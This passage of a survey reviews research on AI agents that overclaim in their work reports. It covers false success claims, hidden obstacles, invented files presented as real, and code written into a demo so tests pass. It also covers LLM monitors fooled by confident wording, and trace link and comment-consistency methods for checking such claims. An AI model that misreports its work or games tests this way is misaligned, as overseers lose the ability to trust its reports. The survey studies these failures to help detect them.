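False successes made up 45 percent of failures in the airline tasks, 47 percent in the shop tasks, and only 3 percent in the telecom tasks. The simulated telecom customer can check the result independently, which may discourage false claims or expose them before the conversation ends. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because the telecom data contain only 15 false successes and the tasks differ in other ways.

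### How confident language misled LLM judges

Companies often use an LLM judge to monitor their agents, so Advani tested whether judges could pick out the false successes. Advani measured this with AUROC, the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Advani tested five judges with five prompts each on the customer service conversations. The best score, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the agent's closing message was removed. The same judge scored 0.576 with the full conversation. A full description of the task, including the expected actions, did not raise the best score.

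The judges seemed to take confident language as evidence of success. Three of them rated failure on a scale from 0 to 1, and they scored conversations that ended in an honest admission 0.27 to 0.36 higher than those that ended in a confident claim. In another test, GPT-4o rewrote honest admissions as confident claims and left the rest of each conversation unchanged. Two judges then changed their verdicts on 11 of 45 conversations.

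A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better, with an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. If a person reviewed the most suspicious 10 percent of conversations, the classifier would catch 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge 13 percent. Half of the classifier's flags would be false alarms. The classifier also learned the vocabulary of a particular business, and its AUROC fell below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on shop conversations, or the reverse. It is useful for deciding which reports to check first, but it cannot confirm any of them.

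Advani also reports that judges failed on AppWorld, where the best AUROC was 0.537, but this evidence is much weaker. The judges saw the sequence of calls to the apps without the results. All 200 runs in the test had failed, and the judges were scored on how well they separated agents that wrote "success" from those that wrote "fail". But they were asked whether the agent had completed its task, so a judge that correctly answered no every time, with equal confidence, would have scored 0.5, the same as guessing.

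The OverclaimBench judge had an easier task because a program had already compared the files with the log. It only had to decide whether the report was consistent with a list of facts. Advani's judges also had to establish the facts, and confident wording could mislead them as they did so.

### Tasks that cannot succeed

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, removed any doubt about the outcome by making the tasks impossible. They gave agents 200 ordinary file and search tasks, none of them coding, and put an obstacle in the way of each one. They define the behavior they were looking for with a function Φ, which is 1 if a task appears successful and 0 if it does not:

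Φ(report, goal) > Φ(log, goal)

Both values are either 0 or 1, so this holds only when the report makes the task look successful and the log shows it failed. The definition does not require intent to deceive, despite the title.

In some tasks the tool for reading files was broken, and in others the file did not contain the answer. Sometimes the requested file was unreadable, but a similar one was in the same folder. The remaining tasks asked the agent to download a file when it had no download tool or the file did not exist. Averaged over eleven models from 2025 or earlier, agents hid the problem in 54 to 76 percent of runs, depending on the obstacle.

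Some agents went further and created the missing file themselves. When the requested file did not exist online, they presented an invented one as real in 45 percent of runs. GPT-5 also often invented files, but it labeled them as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest.

The wording of the request greatly affected how often agents hid problems. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list, which left the agent little room to mention a problem. When Guo and colleagues removed this requirement for three of the worst models, the share of hidden failures fell from 87.5–95 percent to 47.5–72.5 percent. Explicitly telling the models not to guess and to report anything unusual also helped, but they still hid the problem in 25–50 percent of runs.

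*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark that includes coding tasks, found more deception when the prompt urged the agent to succeed than when it was neutral. A script that accepts only "pass" or "fail" from a coding agent may therefore encourage false reports. The rates for impossible tasks don't show how often agents make false reports in ordinary work, where they often succeed and have no failure to conceal.

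### High scores without the requested software

An agent can also report a good test result truthfully and still not deliver what the user wanted. In *AgentSWE*, coding agents built or improved other agents and could try their work on a few example cases. *AgentSWE* then tested the finished agents on cases the builders had not seen. Eleven of the agents built from scratch scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases.

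The researchers compared each final report only with the builder's own actions, the files it delivered and the feedback it received, so a bad result on the unseen cases did not make a report false. All nine contradicted reports were among the 40 that claimed completion, a rate of 22.5 percent. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure was contradicted. If the two groups had been equally unreliable, the chance of all nine falling among the 40 would be less than 2 percent. Part of the difference may arise because a report that admits failure makes fewer claims of success that could be wrong.

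In four of the nine cases, the agent vouched for code without having run the final version. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output on both examples, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The log would show a successful test, so a reviewer would have to compare file versions to notice the problem.

The agents that these builders delivered also made false claims. Some tasks required the builder to add features to an existing agent, and builders delivered an agent in 33 of these runs. In 13 of those 33 runs, the delivered agent later reported an outcome that its logs or files contradicted. One reported that it had applied a change exactly once when it had not applied it at all.

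In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked GitHub's Copilot agent to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library, meaning code that other programs can use. They scored the result with 222 tests whose code the agent could not read. A library does nothing visible on its own, so the tests operated a small demo application that was supposed to use it. They ran this single task 18 times with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

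In the six runs without access to the tests, the agent always delivered a real but incomplete library and passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other twelve, it could run the tests and see which failed. It did so in eleven and passed 221 or 222 tests each time. But in seven of those eleven, at least one of four major features worked only because the agent had written it directly into the demo. The library's own version was unused or did not exist.

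To confirm this, Ma and colleagues replaced parts of the library with code that does nothing. In one run with a perfect score, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, so the library could not have been handling the resizing. In another run with a perfect score, where the demo did use the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

In a study by Ma and colleagues, one agent reported that it had implemented "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" and that 222 tests had passed. The test count was nearly right, as the researchers' final count was 221. But the agent had put the entire program in one file of 1,758 lines and had not created a library. Rerunning the tests would not have exposed this. The researchers quote three such reports but did not check every report for false claims, so they give no overclaim rate. They tested only two models on one task,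 so the study also can't show how common the problem is in general.

### Why the rates differ

Overclaiming rates from real sessions and controlled tests range from about 2 to 80 percent, mostly because the researchers counted different things and left out different cases.

| Study | Unit | Denominator | What counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Claim | 2,356 claims in real reports | The records contradict or do not support it | About 20% |
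| Yang and colleagues | Report | 435 real reports | At least one such claim | 37.2% |
| Transluce | Session | 4,788 real sessions | The agent's messages would mislead a reasonable user | 34.7% |
| Transluce | Session | 4,788 real sessions | The same, with flagrant conduct or serious consequences | 1.8% |
| *AgentSWE* | Report | 61 final reports | The builder's records contradict it | 14.8% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Claim | 2,014 claims of success | The task had failed | 70.8% |
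| Advani, AppWorld | Run | 1,879 failed runs with a status | The agent claimed success | 75.8% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | Run | 9,876 conversations | The task failed and the agent claimed a completed action | 6.2% |
| Guo and colleagues | Run | Impossible tasks, by type of obstacle | The agent hid the problem | 54–76% |
| OverclaimBench | Run | 774 incomplete reviews | The report hid or denied the gap | 80.4% |
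| OverclaimBench | Run | 1,140 reviews | The report hid or denied the gap | 54.6% |
| OverclaimBench | Run | 1,140 reviews | The report explicitly denied the gap | 35.9% |

The highest overclaiming rates count only the runs in which the agent fell short. Multiplying such a rate by the share of runs that fell short gives the rate for all runs. In OverclaimBench, agents left 67.9 percent of reviews incomplete and hid the gap in 80.4 percent of those, so the overall rate was 54.6 percent. If they left only 20 percent incomplete and hid the gap just as often, the overall rate would be 16 percent. A more capable agent can therefore produce fewer misleading reports without being more honest about its failures.

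The overclaiming rate also depends on whether it is counted per claim or per report. The real reports contained about five claims each. If each claim had an independent one in five chance of being false, about 67 percent of reports would contain at least one overclaim (1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67). The actual figure was 37 percent, so overclaims tend to occur together in the same reports. A reviewer who finds one should check the report's other claims more carefully.

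Three of the rates are close to 36 percent by coincidence. The two from real sessions cover claims of every kind, while OverclaimBench measured only false statements about which files the agent had read, in reviews deliberately made long enough to encourage agents to skip some files.

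## Finding the code that a claim is about

To check the claim "I added retries to the payment client", a reviewer first has to find the payment client's code. That takes seconds in a small project but can be slow in one with thousands of files. Engineers have the same problem with requirements, because the trace links between requirements and code are often missing or out of date. Trace link recovery reconstructs these links automatically. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that recovered links are mostly used for maintenance and for checking that requirements and code agree. A reviewer can use the same methods to search for the code behind an agent's claim, with the claim in place of the requirement.

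### The steps of trace link recovery

Most methods follow the same steps:

1. Split both sides into units. A requirement unit may be a sentence or a whole use case, which describes how someone uses the system to get something done. A code unit may be a file, a class or a function.
2. Represent each unit in a form that a program can compare, such as a list of its words.
3. Score each pair of units for how closely they seem to be related.
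4. Keep the pairs that score above a threshold, or rank the code units for each requirement and keep the top few.
5. Have a person accept or reject the proposed links.

Wang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *R2Code*, write the third and fourth steps as a formula. A function s gives each requirement r and code unit c a score between 0 and 1, and the program proposes the links

L = {(r, c) : s(r, c) ≥ θ}

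where θ is the threshold. Lowering θ finds more of the true links but also lets in more false ones, so recall rises and precision usually falls.

The size of the units matters too. In eTour, a tourism system that researchers often use for testing, one 281-line file has only 30 lines that relate to a particular use case. A program that compares whole files can miss the connection because the other 251 lines are about something else. Smaller units avoid this problem, but there are more pairs to score and each unit has fewer words to compare.

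### A false claim with a correct link

The simplest representation is a yes-or-no term vector, which has a 1 for each word that a unit contains and a 0 for every other word. Programs often compare two such vectors by their cosine:

cosine = shared terms / √(terms in the claim × terms in the file)

Suppose an agent reports that it added retries with backoff (increasingly long waits between attempts) to the payment client, but it actually added nothing. Removing common words such as "the" from the claim leaves four terms: payment, client, retry and backoff.

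| File | Terms | Shared with the claim | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment client, with no retry code | payment, client, request, timeout | 2 | 2/√(4 × 4) = 0.50 |
| Unrelated file | four terms, one of them in the claim | 1 | 1/√(4 × 4) = 0.25 |
| Payment client, if retry and backoff were really added | payment, client, request, timeout, retry, backoff | 4 | 4/√(4 × 6) = 0.82 |

With a threshold of 0.4, the program correctly links the false claim to the payment client, which is the file the claim is about, and ignores the unrelated file. A link shows only that a text and a piece of code are related, so a false claim can still be linked correctly.

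A higher threshold, such as 0.6, would not reliably catch false claims, because the score depends on the words in the file, not on what the code does. If the agent had only left a comment about adding "retry" and "backoff" later, the file could have the same six terms and score 0.82. If it had written working retry code but used the words "attempt" and "delay", the file would score 2/√(4 × 6) = 0.41, so the true claim would score lower than the false one did.

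### From shared words to language models

The vector space model, one of the earliest methods, works much like this example but gives some words more weight than others. A common scheme, TF-IDF, gives more weight to words that are frequent in one unit and rare in the rest of the project, so "backoff" would probably count for more than "client". Latent semantic indexing also uses information about which words occur together. It compresses the table of words and documents into fewer dimensions, which places words that tend to appear in the same documents close together. If "retry" and "attempt" often appear in the same files, a claim that mentions "retry" can match a file that contains only "attempt".

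These methods work less well when requirements and code use different vocabularies. In *Natural Language-Programming Language Software Traceability Link Recovery Needs More than Textual Similarity*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured word overlap across 99 open-source projects. For each pair of documents, they divided the number of shared words by the total number of distinct words in both. This ratio was 94 percent higher for linked pairs of requirements and code than for unlinked pairs, and 465 percent higher for linked pairs of issues (bug reports and feature requests) and the commits that address them. The best system for linking issues to commits had an F1 of about 0.95, compared with about 0.70 for requirements and code.

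Neural encoders try to get around the difference in vocabulary. They turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and learn to give related texts similar embeddings even if they share few words. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Synergistic Enhancement of Requirement-to-Code Traceability*, describe the move from networks trained from scratch to models such as BERT and CodeBERT, which learn first from large collections of text or code and then from known trace links. Few projects have enough known links for this training, so Zhang and colleagues had an LLM write new code for existing requirements and new requirements for existing code. Training on these extra pairs improved an existing method by up to 27 percent.

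An LLM can also judge pairs without training on the project. LiSSA, a system by Fuchß and colleagues, first uses embeddings to retrieve the 20 code files most similar to a requirement. It then asks an LLM, separately for each file, whether the file is linked to the requirement, and keeps the files for which the answer is yes. The LLM doesn't have to examine every file in the project, but a file that the first step misses cannot be linked.

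R2Code makes the comparison more structured. An LLM breaks each requirement into its intent, actions, conditions and outputs, and breaks the code into four matching parts. It scores how well each part of the code fits the corresponding part of the requirement, and vice versa. It then writes an explanation of the proposed link, and a second prompt checks whether this explanation is consistent with the requirement. This check would be unsafe for verifying an agent's claim, because it doesn't compare the explanation with the code. An explanation could describe a retry loop that isn't in the code and still be consistent with a requirement for retries.

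The wording of the prompt also affects the result. In TraceLLM, Alturayeif and colleagues refined their prompts on one part of the data and tested them on another, using eight LLMs. They found that including varied examples of linked and unlinked pairs worked particularly well. But they linked requirements to designs and regulations, and use cases to tests and diagrams, so their scores don't measure how well the method would find code.

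Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches*, took advantage of newer models' ability to read much more text at once. They dropped the retrieval step and gave GPT-5 one requirement together with all the project's code files. They tried three designs:

- TRACER, a single agent, lists the linked files in one pass.
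- CORRECTOR adds a critic that looks for wrong links and an author that revises the list.
- DEBATER has one agent argue for links and another argue against them. Each then responds to the other's choices, and a judge decides.

### How accurate the links are

Banerjee and colleagues tested these designs on three Java projects for which people had already established the correct links.

| Project | Subject | Requirements | Code files | Possible pairs | True links |
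|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour | Tourism | 58 | 116 | 6,728 | 308 |
| iTrust | Healthcare | 131 | 226 | 29,606 | 286 |
| Dronology | Drone control | 57 | 184 | 10,488 | 393 |

Fewer than 5 percent of the possible pairs in each project are true links. A program that proposed no links at all would therefore be right about more than 95 percent of the pairs, which is why researchers report precision and recall instead. Many also report F2, a version of F1 that gives recall more weight because a missing link is harder for a reviewer to find than a wrong one is to reject:

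F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The researchers used two prompts. The conservative one asked for linked files, and the broad one added an instruction to prefer false positives over false negatives. The percentages in the table below are averages over the three projects, and the last two columns are totals.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F2 | Links proposed | True links found (of 987) |
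|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA with GPT-5 | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% | 961 | 401 |
| TRACER, conservative prompt | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% | 1,173 | 473 |
| TRACER, broad prompt | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% | 4,759 | 788 |
| CORRECTOR, broad prompt | 26.9% | 66.5% | 49.4% | 2,655 | 640 |
| DEBATER, conservative prompt | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% | 1,741 | 571 |
| DEBATER, broad prompt | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% | 3,062 | 682 |

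The retrieval step seriously limited LiSSA's recall. On iTrust, the 20 files retrieved for each requirement included only 152 of the 286 true links, so even a perfect LLM could not have exceeded 53 percent recall. TRACER with the broad prompt reached 86 percent recall on the same project. But across all three projects, a reviewer would have had to reject about five of its links for every one they accepted. The debate reduced this work but also discarded some true links.

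All these methods used a version of GPT-5 from August 2025. Newer models may do better, but they won't necessarily find more links. When GPT-5 replaced the older GPT-4o in LiSSA, precision on eTour rose from 41 to 54 percent, but recall fell from 73 to 55 percent because GPT-5 accepted fewer pairs.

Comparing scores between studies is risky, even when they use projects with the same name, because the versions can differ. R2Code's F1 scores on five projects, between 0.71 and 0.76, are much higher than the results above, but its version of iTrust has 335 requirements, 1,818 code units and 1,156 true links. The old vector space model scores 0.59 on that version. On the version with 131 requirements, *How Requirements Quality Makes (or Breaks) Traceability Link Recovery* (Hey and Frattini, 2026) reports only 0.22 for the same model, even with the threshold that gave it the best score.

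A fairer measure of R2Code's progress is its gain over a simpler combination of retrieval and an LLM on the same data, from 0.69 to 0.73 on iTrust. Even this figure needs some caution, because Wang and colleagues report a recall of 0.705 but count 1,156 correct links for R2Code in their cost calculation, which would be every true link.

Results also vary by project. Zou and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro pairs of requirements and code from twelve projects, and its F1 ranged from 0.38 to 0.80. A team that wants to use such a tool on agents' claims would need to test it on its own code.

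### Requirements that are easy or hard to trace

Some of this variation comes from how people write requirements. Hey and Frattini labeled 189 use cases from eTour and iTrust for 28 supposed quality defects, then ran five link recovery methods on them. Sixteen of the defects were common enough to analyze, and 13 of these had at least a weak effect on the results.

Links were harder to recover when the text had long steps, negations, pronouns such as "it" or "this", or sentences that did not begin by naming who or what acts. Spreading one function over several use cases also made recovery harder, because each use case then contained only some of the useful words. But implementation details, which textbooks advise writers to leave out, helped slightly, probably because they bring the requirement's vocabulary closer to the code's.

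Surprisingly, use cases that combined several functions also did better. Those linked to twelve files had a precision about 0.2 higher than those with the fewest links. However, Hey and Frattini measured this defect by counting the true links. A program that proposes ten files for a use case is likely to be right more often if twelve files are correct than if only one is, so the effect may have little to do with how the use cases were written.

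These results suggest that the claim "`PaymentClient.send` now retries after a timeout" should be easier to trace than "This now handles failures properly". A team could make claims easier to check by asking its agent to name the file and function in each one, but an agent can name the right function and still be wrong about what the function does.

Banerjee and colleagues found that TRACER relied heavily on file names and comments. This worked well on iTrust, where nearly every class has a description. In eTour, some comments were mistranslated from Italian, and one described a function as returning nothing when it found a match, the opposite of what it did. Coding agents often write comments along with the code, so an agent that wrongly believes it has added retries may also leave a comment saying that it has. A tool that relies on comments could then count that comment as support for the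 claim.

Some connections can be found only by following the code from file to file. In one iTrust use case, a doctor can view a lab procedure with the patient's name. The procedure's record contains only an ID number, and the code that turns this number into a name is in an authentication file that contains no reference to lab procedures. TRACER with the conservative prompt missed this file, but DEBATER found it. Other methods handle such cases by starting from a file that is already linked and following the calls and imports between files.

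Requirements that apply throughout a system are the hardest to match to code. One in Dronology reads, "Each waypoint shall be specified using coordinates that include longitude latitude and altitude." A waypoint is a point on a drone's route. The official answer lists 76 files. TRACER found two of them with the conservative prompt and 28 with the broad prompt, which also returned a similar number of wrong files. Some of the 76 are debatable, such as a file called DummyLockObject, but the result suggests that a check of a claim containing "each" or "all" could miss much of the relevant code.

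### Looking for what is absent

The methods described so far look for code that matches a text. But an overclaim often describes something that is not in the code. Two older methods were designed to find such gaps.

*Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1995) compares an engineer's sketch of a system with its code. The engineer draws the main components as boxes and the expected calls between them as arrows, then writes a mapping that assigns files to boxes. For example, the mapping might assign every file with "pager" in its name to the Pager box. A tool extracts the calls between functions from the code, uses the mapping to convert them into arrows between boxes, and compares these with the engineer's arrows.

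If H is the set of arrows the engineer drew and S is the set of arrows found in the code, the tool computes three results:

- Convergences, H ∩ S, are arrows in both the sketch and the code.
- Divergences, S − H, are arrows in the code that the engineer did not draw.
- Absences, H − S, are arrows that the engineer drew but the code does not have.

In the main example, a developer studied how NetBSD, an operating system, manages memory. The system had about 250,000 lines of code, but he needed only seven lines to map the parts that interested him. The tool found unexpected calls from the file system to the pager, and none of the calls he had expected from the pager to the file system. He drew and revised several models in a one-hour session. An engineer at Microsoft later used the method on Excel, which had more than a million lines of code. That took a mapping of almost 1,000 entries and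 four weeks of repeated comparisons.

The same comparison can test an agent's report. Suppose the agent writes that the checkout page uses the payment client, which now calls a new retry helper. In the code, the checkout page does call the client, but the client calls only an audit log. The connection from checkout to client is a convergence, the call to the audit log is a divergence, and the claimed call to the retry helper is an absence. Unlike the cosine score, this check catches the false claim, because it looks for a specific call instead of similar words.

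The comparison does not show whether an existing call does what the agent claims. A convergence would appear even if the retry helper contained no working code. The comparison can also be wrong if the mapping assigns a file to the wrong box. The technique is still not fully automatic, because an architect has to declare the intended structure and map the code to it (*Discovering the Relation Between Architectural Models and Reference Architectures*, 2026).

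*Detecting Inconsistencies in Software Architecture Documentation Using Traceability Link Recovery*, by Keim, Corallo and colleagues, compares a prose description of a system's architecture with a formal model of its components. Their program picks out words in the text that look like component names and links them to components in the model with similar spellings. Any name or component left without a link may be an inconsistency.

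In one example, the text mentions a facade, user management, a database and a component called Common. The model has the first three and a Cache. Cache is an "unmentioned" element because it appears only in the model, and Common is a "missing" element because it appears only in the text.

These categories correspond closely to those of a reflexion model, and both can describe an agent's report:

| Report and work | Reflexion model | Architecture documentation |
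|---|---|---|
| Claimed and present | Convergence | Linked element |
| Present but unclaimed | Divergence | Unmentioned element |
| Claimed but absent | Absence | Missing element |

Keim and colleagues' program had an F1 of 0.81 for links. It classified unmentioned elements with an accuracy of 0.93 and missing elements with an accuracy of 0.75. Missing elements, which are the ones that correspond to overclaims, are harder because the program must first decide which words in the text refer to components. For instance, "Java" and "CPU" look like component names but usually are not.

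To reduce false alarms, the program ignores possibly missing elements that the text mentions only once. That may be sensible for a long architecture document, but it would be a poor rule for an agent's report, which may mention a feature only once. The study also compares text with a model rather than with code, so its accuracy may not hold for code.

### What carries over to agents' reports

The code for an agent's claim should usually be easier to find than the code for an old requirement. A trace link program has to search the entire project, but an agent's diff shows which files it changed. If the diff covers six files, an LLM can read all of them without a retrieval step, and a person may not need a program. A claim such as "I added a retry helper" is worth checking further if the diff has no matching change.

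Such a claim may still be true. The helper may have existed before the agent started, or a later commit may contain the change. An outcome claim such as "all tests pass" may have no single piece of code to link to. To check a claim that the agent removed something, such as the old login page, a reviewer should confirm that it is in the previous version and not in the new one.

Comparing the report with the agent's commit messages could help a reviewer find the right commit, since links between issues and commits are highly accurate. But the reviewer may still need to check the code. If the agent wrote both the report and the messages, it may have made the same mistake in each, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is true.

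The diff is much less useful for checking claims about every item of a certain kind. Suppose an agent reports that it added a request limit to all endpoints, the addresses where a web service accepts requests. The diff shows the limit on eleven endpoints. To check whether the service has others, the reviewer needs a full list of endpoints, which the agent's report does not include.

Sometimes a program can produce that list from the code. If the web framework lists fourteen endpoints and only eleven have a visible limit, the reviewer should check whether shared code applies the limit to the other three, since one change in a diff can affect every endpoint. Similarly, OverclaimBench could detect false claims about reading every file because the folder supplied a complete list of files.

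Other claims, such as "All changes are in place" in the dropdown case, don't come with a list of places to check. An LLM can suggest some, but in the waypoint example it missed 48 of 76 files even when prompted to search broadly. A reviewer who relied on its list could conclude that the agent had covered everything when the agent and the LLM had missed the same places. Developers can make such lists more reliable by recording links in the code as they write it. Once they have found the right code, they still need to judge whether it does what the claim or requirement describes.

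## Detecting comments and documentation that no longer match the code

Programmers usually write a comment next to the code it describes, so a program that checks comments doesn't have to search for the right code. It only has to decide whether the comment is true of the code, a task called inconsistency detection. Researchers have built tools for this since at least 2007. Most of these tools look for text that used to be true. An agent's claim may have been false from the start, so the tools may be less suited to checking work reports than they seem.

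### With and without the old code

*Deep Just-In-Time Inconsistency Detection Between Comments and Source Code* (Panthaplackel, Li and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two settings. In the post hoc setting, a detector receives a comment and the current code and checks whether they agree. In the just-in-time setting, the detector runs when a developer changes the code, before the change enters the project. It also receives the old code and checks whether the comment still holds after the change.

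The old code helps detect outdated comments because it shows what changed. In Apache Ignite, a database project, a comment said a function returned an array, and a developer then changed the function to return a set. The word "array" in the comment matched the return type the developer had just removed. In Alluxio, a storage project, a developer changed the type of an input called `key`, but the comment remained true because it described only what the key was for.

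Just-in-time detection assumes that the comment was true before the change. Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen (2025), in *Larger Is Not Always Better*, state this assumption and warn that a detector learns from wrong examples when the assumption is false.

### Rules and searches for missing names

Early tools turned a few kinds of comment into rules that a program could check. iComment (2007) looked for words such as "must" and "should" in comments about locks and function calls, then analyzed whether the code followed the rule. @tComment (2012) inferred from Java comments whether an input could be null (empty) and tested this by running the code. Fraco, which *HatCUP* (2022) describes as rule-based, finds comments that are likely to become incorrect when a developer renames something in the code.

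*DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2026) gives iComment's precision as 0.61 and @tComment's as 0.48. Some newer tools of this kind exceed 0.95, but each handles only a few types of statement in one programming language.

One way to find outdated documentation is to search the code for the names it mentions. Tan, Wagner and Treude (2022), in *Detecting Outdated Code Element References in Software Repository Documentation*, extract everything from a project's README file and wiki that looks like a name from the code. They count each name's exact matches in the current code and in the code as it was when someone last edited the document. If the count has fallen from one or more to zero, they flag the name as outdated. In Google's glog project, for example, a developer renamed `DGFLAGS_NAMESPACE`, but the old name stayed in the installation guide.

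Of the 918 popular projects that the researchers could check, 28.9 percent had at least one outdated name, and these names had been wrong for 4.7 years on average. They also reported suspected cases to 15 Google projects. Four agreed, four called the report a false alarm and seven did not reply. *Wait, wasn't that code here before?* (Tan and colleagues, 2023) describes a later version of the tool that runs automatically on each pull request.

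Requiring that a name once existed in the code prevents many false alarms, since documents contain many words that only look like code. It also means the search misses invented names. If an agent documents an option called `--retry-limit` that it never created, the count is zero at both points and the search does not flag it.

*We Must Have Missed This Comment* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much this matters. Its tool, ReCite, looks for function names in the comments of the Linux kernel. Of 83,241 mentions, 8,258 matched no function in the current code. ReCite traced each of these back to the commit that introduced it and set aside the 86.9 percent that had matched no function even then.

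Most of the names ReCite set aside were harmless, such as abbreviations or functions from outside the kernel. But in a sample of 400, 17.3 percent referred to kernel functions that were missing. Most of these were typos or names of functions that had already been removed or renamed when the comment's author mentioned them. At that rate, the full set would include about 1,200 mentions of missing functions, more than the 869 that ReCite reported as stale.

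For the mentions that had once been valid, ReCite uses an LLM to identify the intended function, follows it through later renames and deletions, and suggests new wording. Its precision was 89.0 percent in a sample of 200 reports. Sun and colleagues give its recall as 98.9 percent, but ReCite had flagged half of the mentions in the sample they used, while in the whole kernel unflagged mentions outnumber flagged ones by about 95 to 1. Two of the 200 unflagged mentions in the sample were real errors, both involving names that had never been valid. At that rate, ReCite would have missed about 820 errors across the kernel, for a recall of roughly 50 percent, though an estimate based on two cases is very rough.

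Both name searches also raised false alarms on change logs, which correctly mention functions that no longer exist. A work report is largely a change log, so a checker has to separate claims about additions from claims about removals before it searches. For example, "I removed `old_login()`" is true only if the name is gone from the code.

### Classifiers trained on edits

A name search cannot detect when a function still exists but behaves differently. To train a detector for such cases, Panthaplackel and colleagues built labeled examples from the histories of 1,518 Java projects. They labeled the old comment as inconsistent with the new code if a developer had changed the function and comment together, and as consistent if the developer had changed only the function. After they balanced the two groups, 40,688 examples remained.

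The neural networks had an F1 of 0.66 to 0.67 without the old code and 0.77 to 0.78 with it. Adding information about the words in the comment and code raised F1 to about 0.80. A crude rule that flagged any comment sharing a word with deleted code scored 0.68, slightly better than the networks given only the new code.

In *CCISOLVER*, Zhong, Huo and colleagues (2025) inspected 600 examples in which the comment had been labeled inconsistent with the code, and found that 274 of the labels (45.67 percent) were wrong. Usually the developer had only added detail to a comment that was already true, or removed some. Zhong and colleagues removed duplicates and trivial edits, then kept the remaining inconsistencies that at least two of three LLMs voted were real. The resulting dataset, CCIBench, has 22,360 examples.

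CCISolver's detector receives the comment, the code and the diff. One neural network encodes the comment and code, another encodes the diff, and a classifier decides whether the comment still matches the code. During training, GPT-4o writes new examples that resemble some of those the detector got wrong, which raised F1 from 0.866 to 0.895. A separate LLM rewrites only the comments that the detector flags. Human reviewers judged 65 percent of its rewrites successful.

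Nguyen and colleagues improved on this with CARL-CCI, which labels each part of a diff as added, deleted, replaced or kept. It also lists the removed and added code separately, so the model can compare the comment with each. This change accounts for most of the improvement in F1 on CCIBench, from 0.895 to 0.934. CARL-CCI uses a language model with 110 million parameters, yet it outperformed three models of about 7 billion parameters that the researchers trained on the same examples.

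### Asking a language model

General-purpose LLMs can look for comments that don't match the code without being given examples, but they flag too many functions. When Xu and colleagues asked one to list inconsistencies between functions and their documentation, it flagged more than 90 percent of the functions. Many of the inconsistencies it listed were details missing from the documentation, but documentation normally omits details because it is shorter than code.

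DocPrism, their system, sorts inconsistencies into three types:

- An over-promise is documented behavior that the code does not implement. In pandas, a data analysis library, the documentation of one function described recording each successful use of a faster calculation method, but the function only switched a test mode on or off and cleared the old results.
- A direct mismatch is a contradiction. In Hoppscotch, a tool for testing web services, a function should have returned the highest index plus one, according to its documentation. It returned the highest index.
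- An under-promise is behavior that the documentation does not mention.

The LLM receives one function with its documentation and fills in a form. It summarizes both, answers a yes-or-no question about each type of inconsistency, and quotes and explains whatever it finds. An ordinary program then deletes the under-promises. On a test set of 52 functions, this cut the share of flagged functions to 14 percent, compared with 98 percent when the LLM was only told not to report under-promises.

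*READU* (Baek, Krampf and Pradel, 2026) checks README files, guides and similar documents each time a developer commits a change. An LLM first discards commits that are unlikely to affect the documentation, but always keeps commits that edit the documentation directly. Two agents then look for contradictions, one inside the project and the other in outside sources such as the published versions of other software. Finally, another LLM call rejects alerts that are speculative, duplicated or about problems older than the commit.

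In one case, READU found a line in a Linux guide that had become wrong when a developer renamed a field from `mmap` to `mmap_prepare`. Another line used `mmap()` for a different operation and was still right, so replacing the name everywhere would have introduced an error.

| System | Test data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCISolver | 2,130 examples from CCIBench | 89.8% | 89.3% |
| CARL-CCI | The same 2,130 examples | 94.0% | 92.8% |
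| DocPrism | 1,991 functions from 20 projects in four languages | 63% | Not measured |
| READU | 6,000 commits from six projects | 75% | Not measured |

CCISolver's and CARL-CCI's scores look best mainly because their test, CCIBench, was easier. Half of its comments are inconsistent with the code. From the published figures, CCISolver wrongly flags about 10 percent of accurate comments and CARL-CCI about 6 percent. If only one comment in twenty had become false, precision would fall to about 32 percent for CCISolver and 45 percent for CARL-CCI. CCIBench also includes only inconsistencies that at least two LLMs recognized, so it may lack the subtlest ones.

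DocPrism and READU checked real projects as they stood, where most text is probably correct. Their weak point is recall. For functions with their real documentation, Xu and colleagues measured DocPrism's recall only on the set of 52. It was 71 percent, but only six or seven of those functions were inconsistent. On the examples from Panthaplackel and colleagues, which have unreliable labels, DocPrism's recall was 59 percent. A report that passes either check could still contain many false claims.

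### Claims that were never true

A stale comment and an overclaim can both misdescribe the current code, but the stale comment was once true. Suppose an agent reports that it added retries to a payment client. The table shows whether "the client retries failed payments" is true of the code before and after the agent's work.

| Case | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| A comment about retries that has become stale | True | False |
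| The agent added retries, as it claims | False | True |
| The agent added nothing | False | False |
| The client already had retries, and the agent takes credit | True | True |

Just-in-time detectors learn to recognize the pattern in the top row. Nguyen and colleagues express the idea with a function f, which is 1 if the comment relates to a piece of code and 0 if it does not:

- Inconsistent: f(removed code) = 1 and f(added code) = 0
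- Consistent: f(removed code) = 0 and f(added code) = 0

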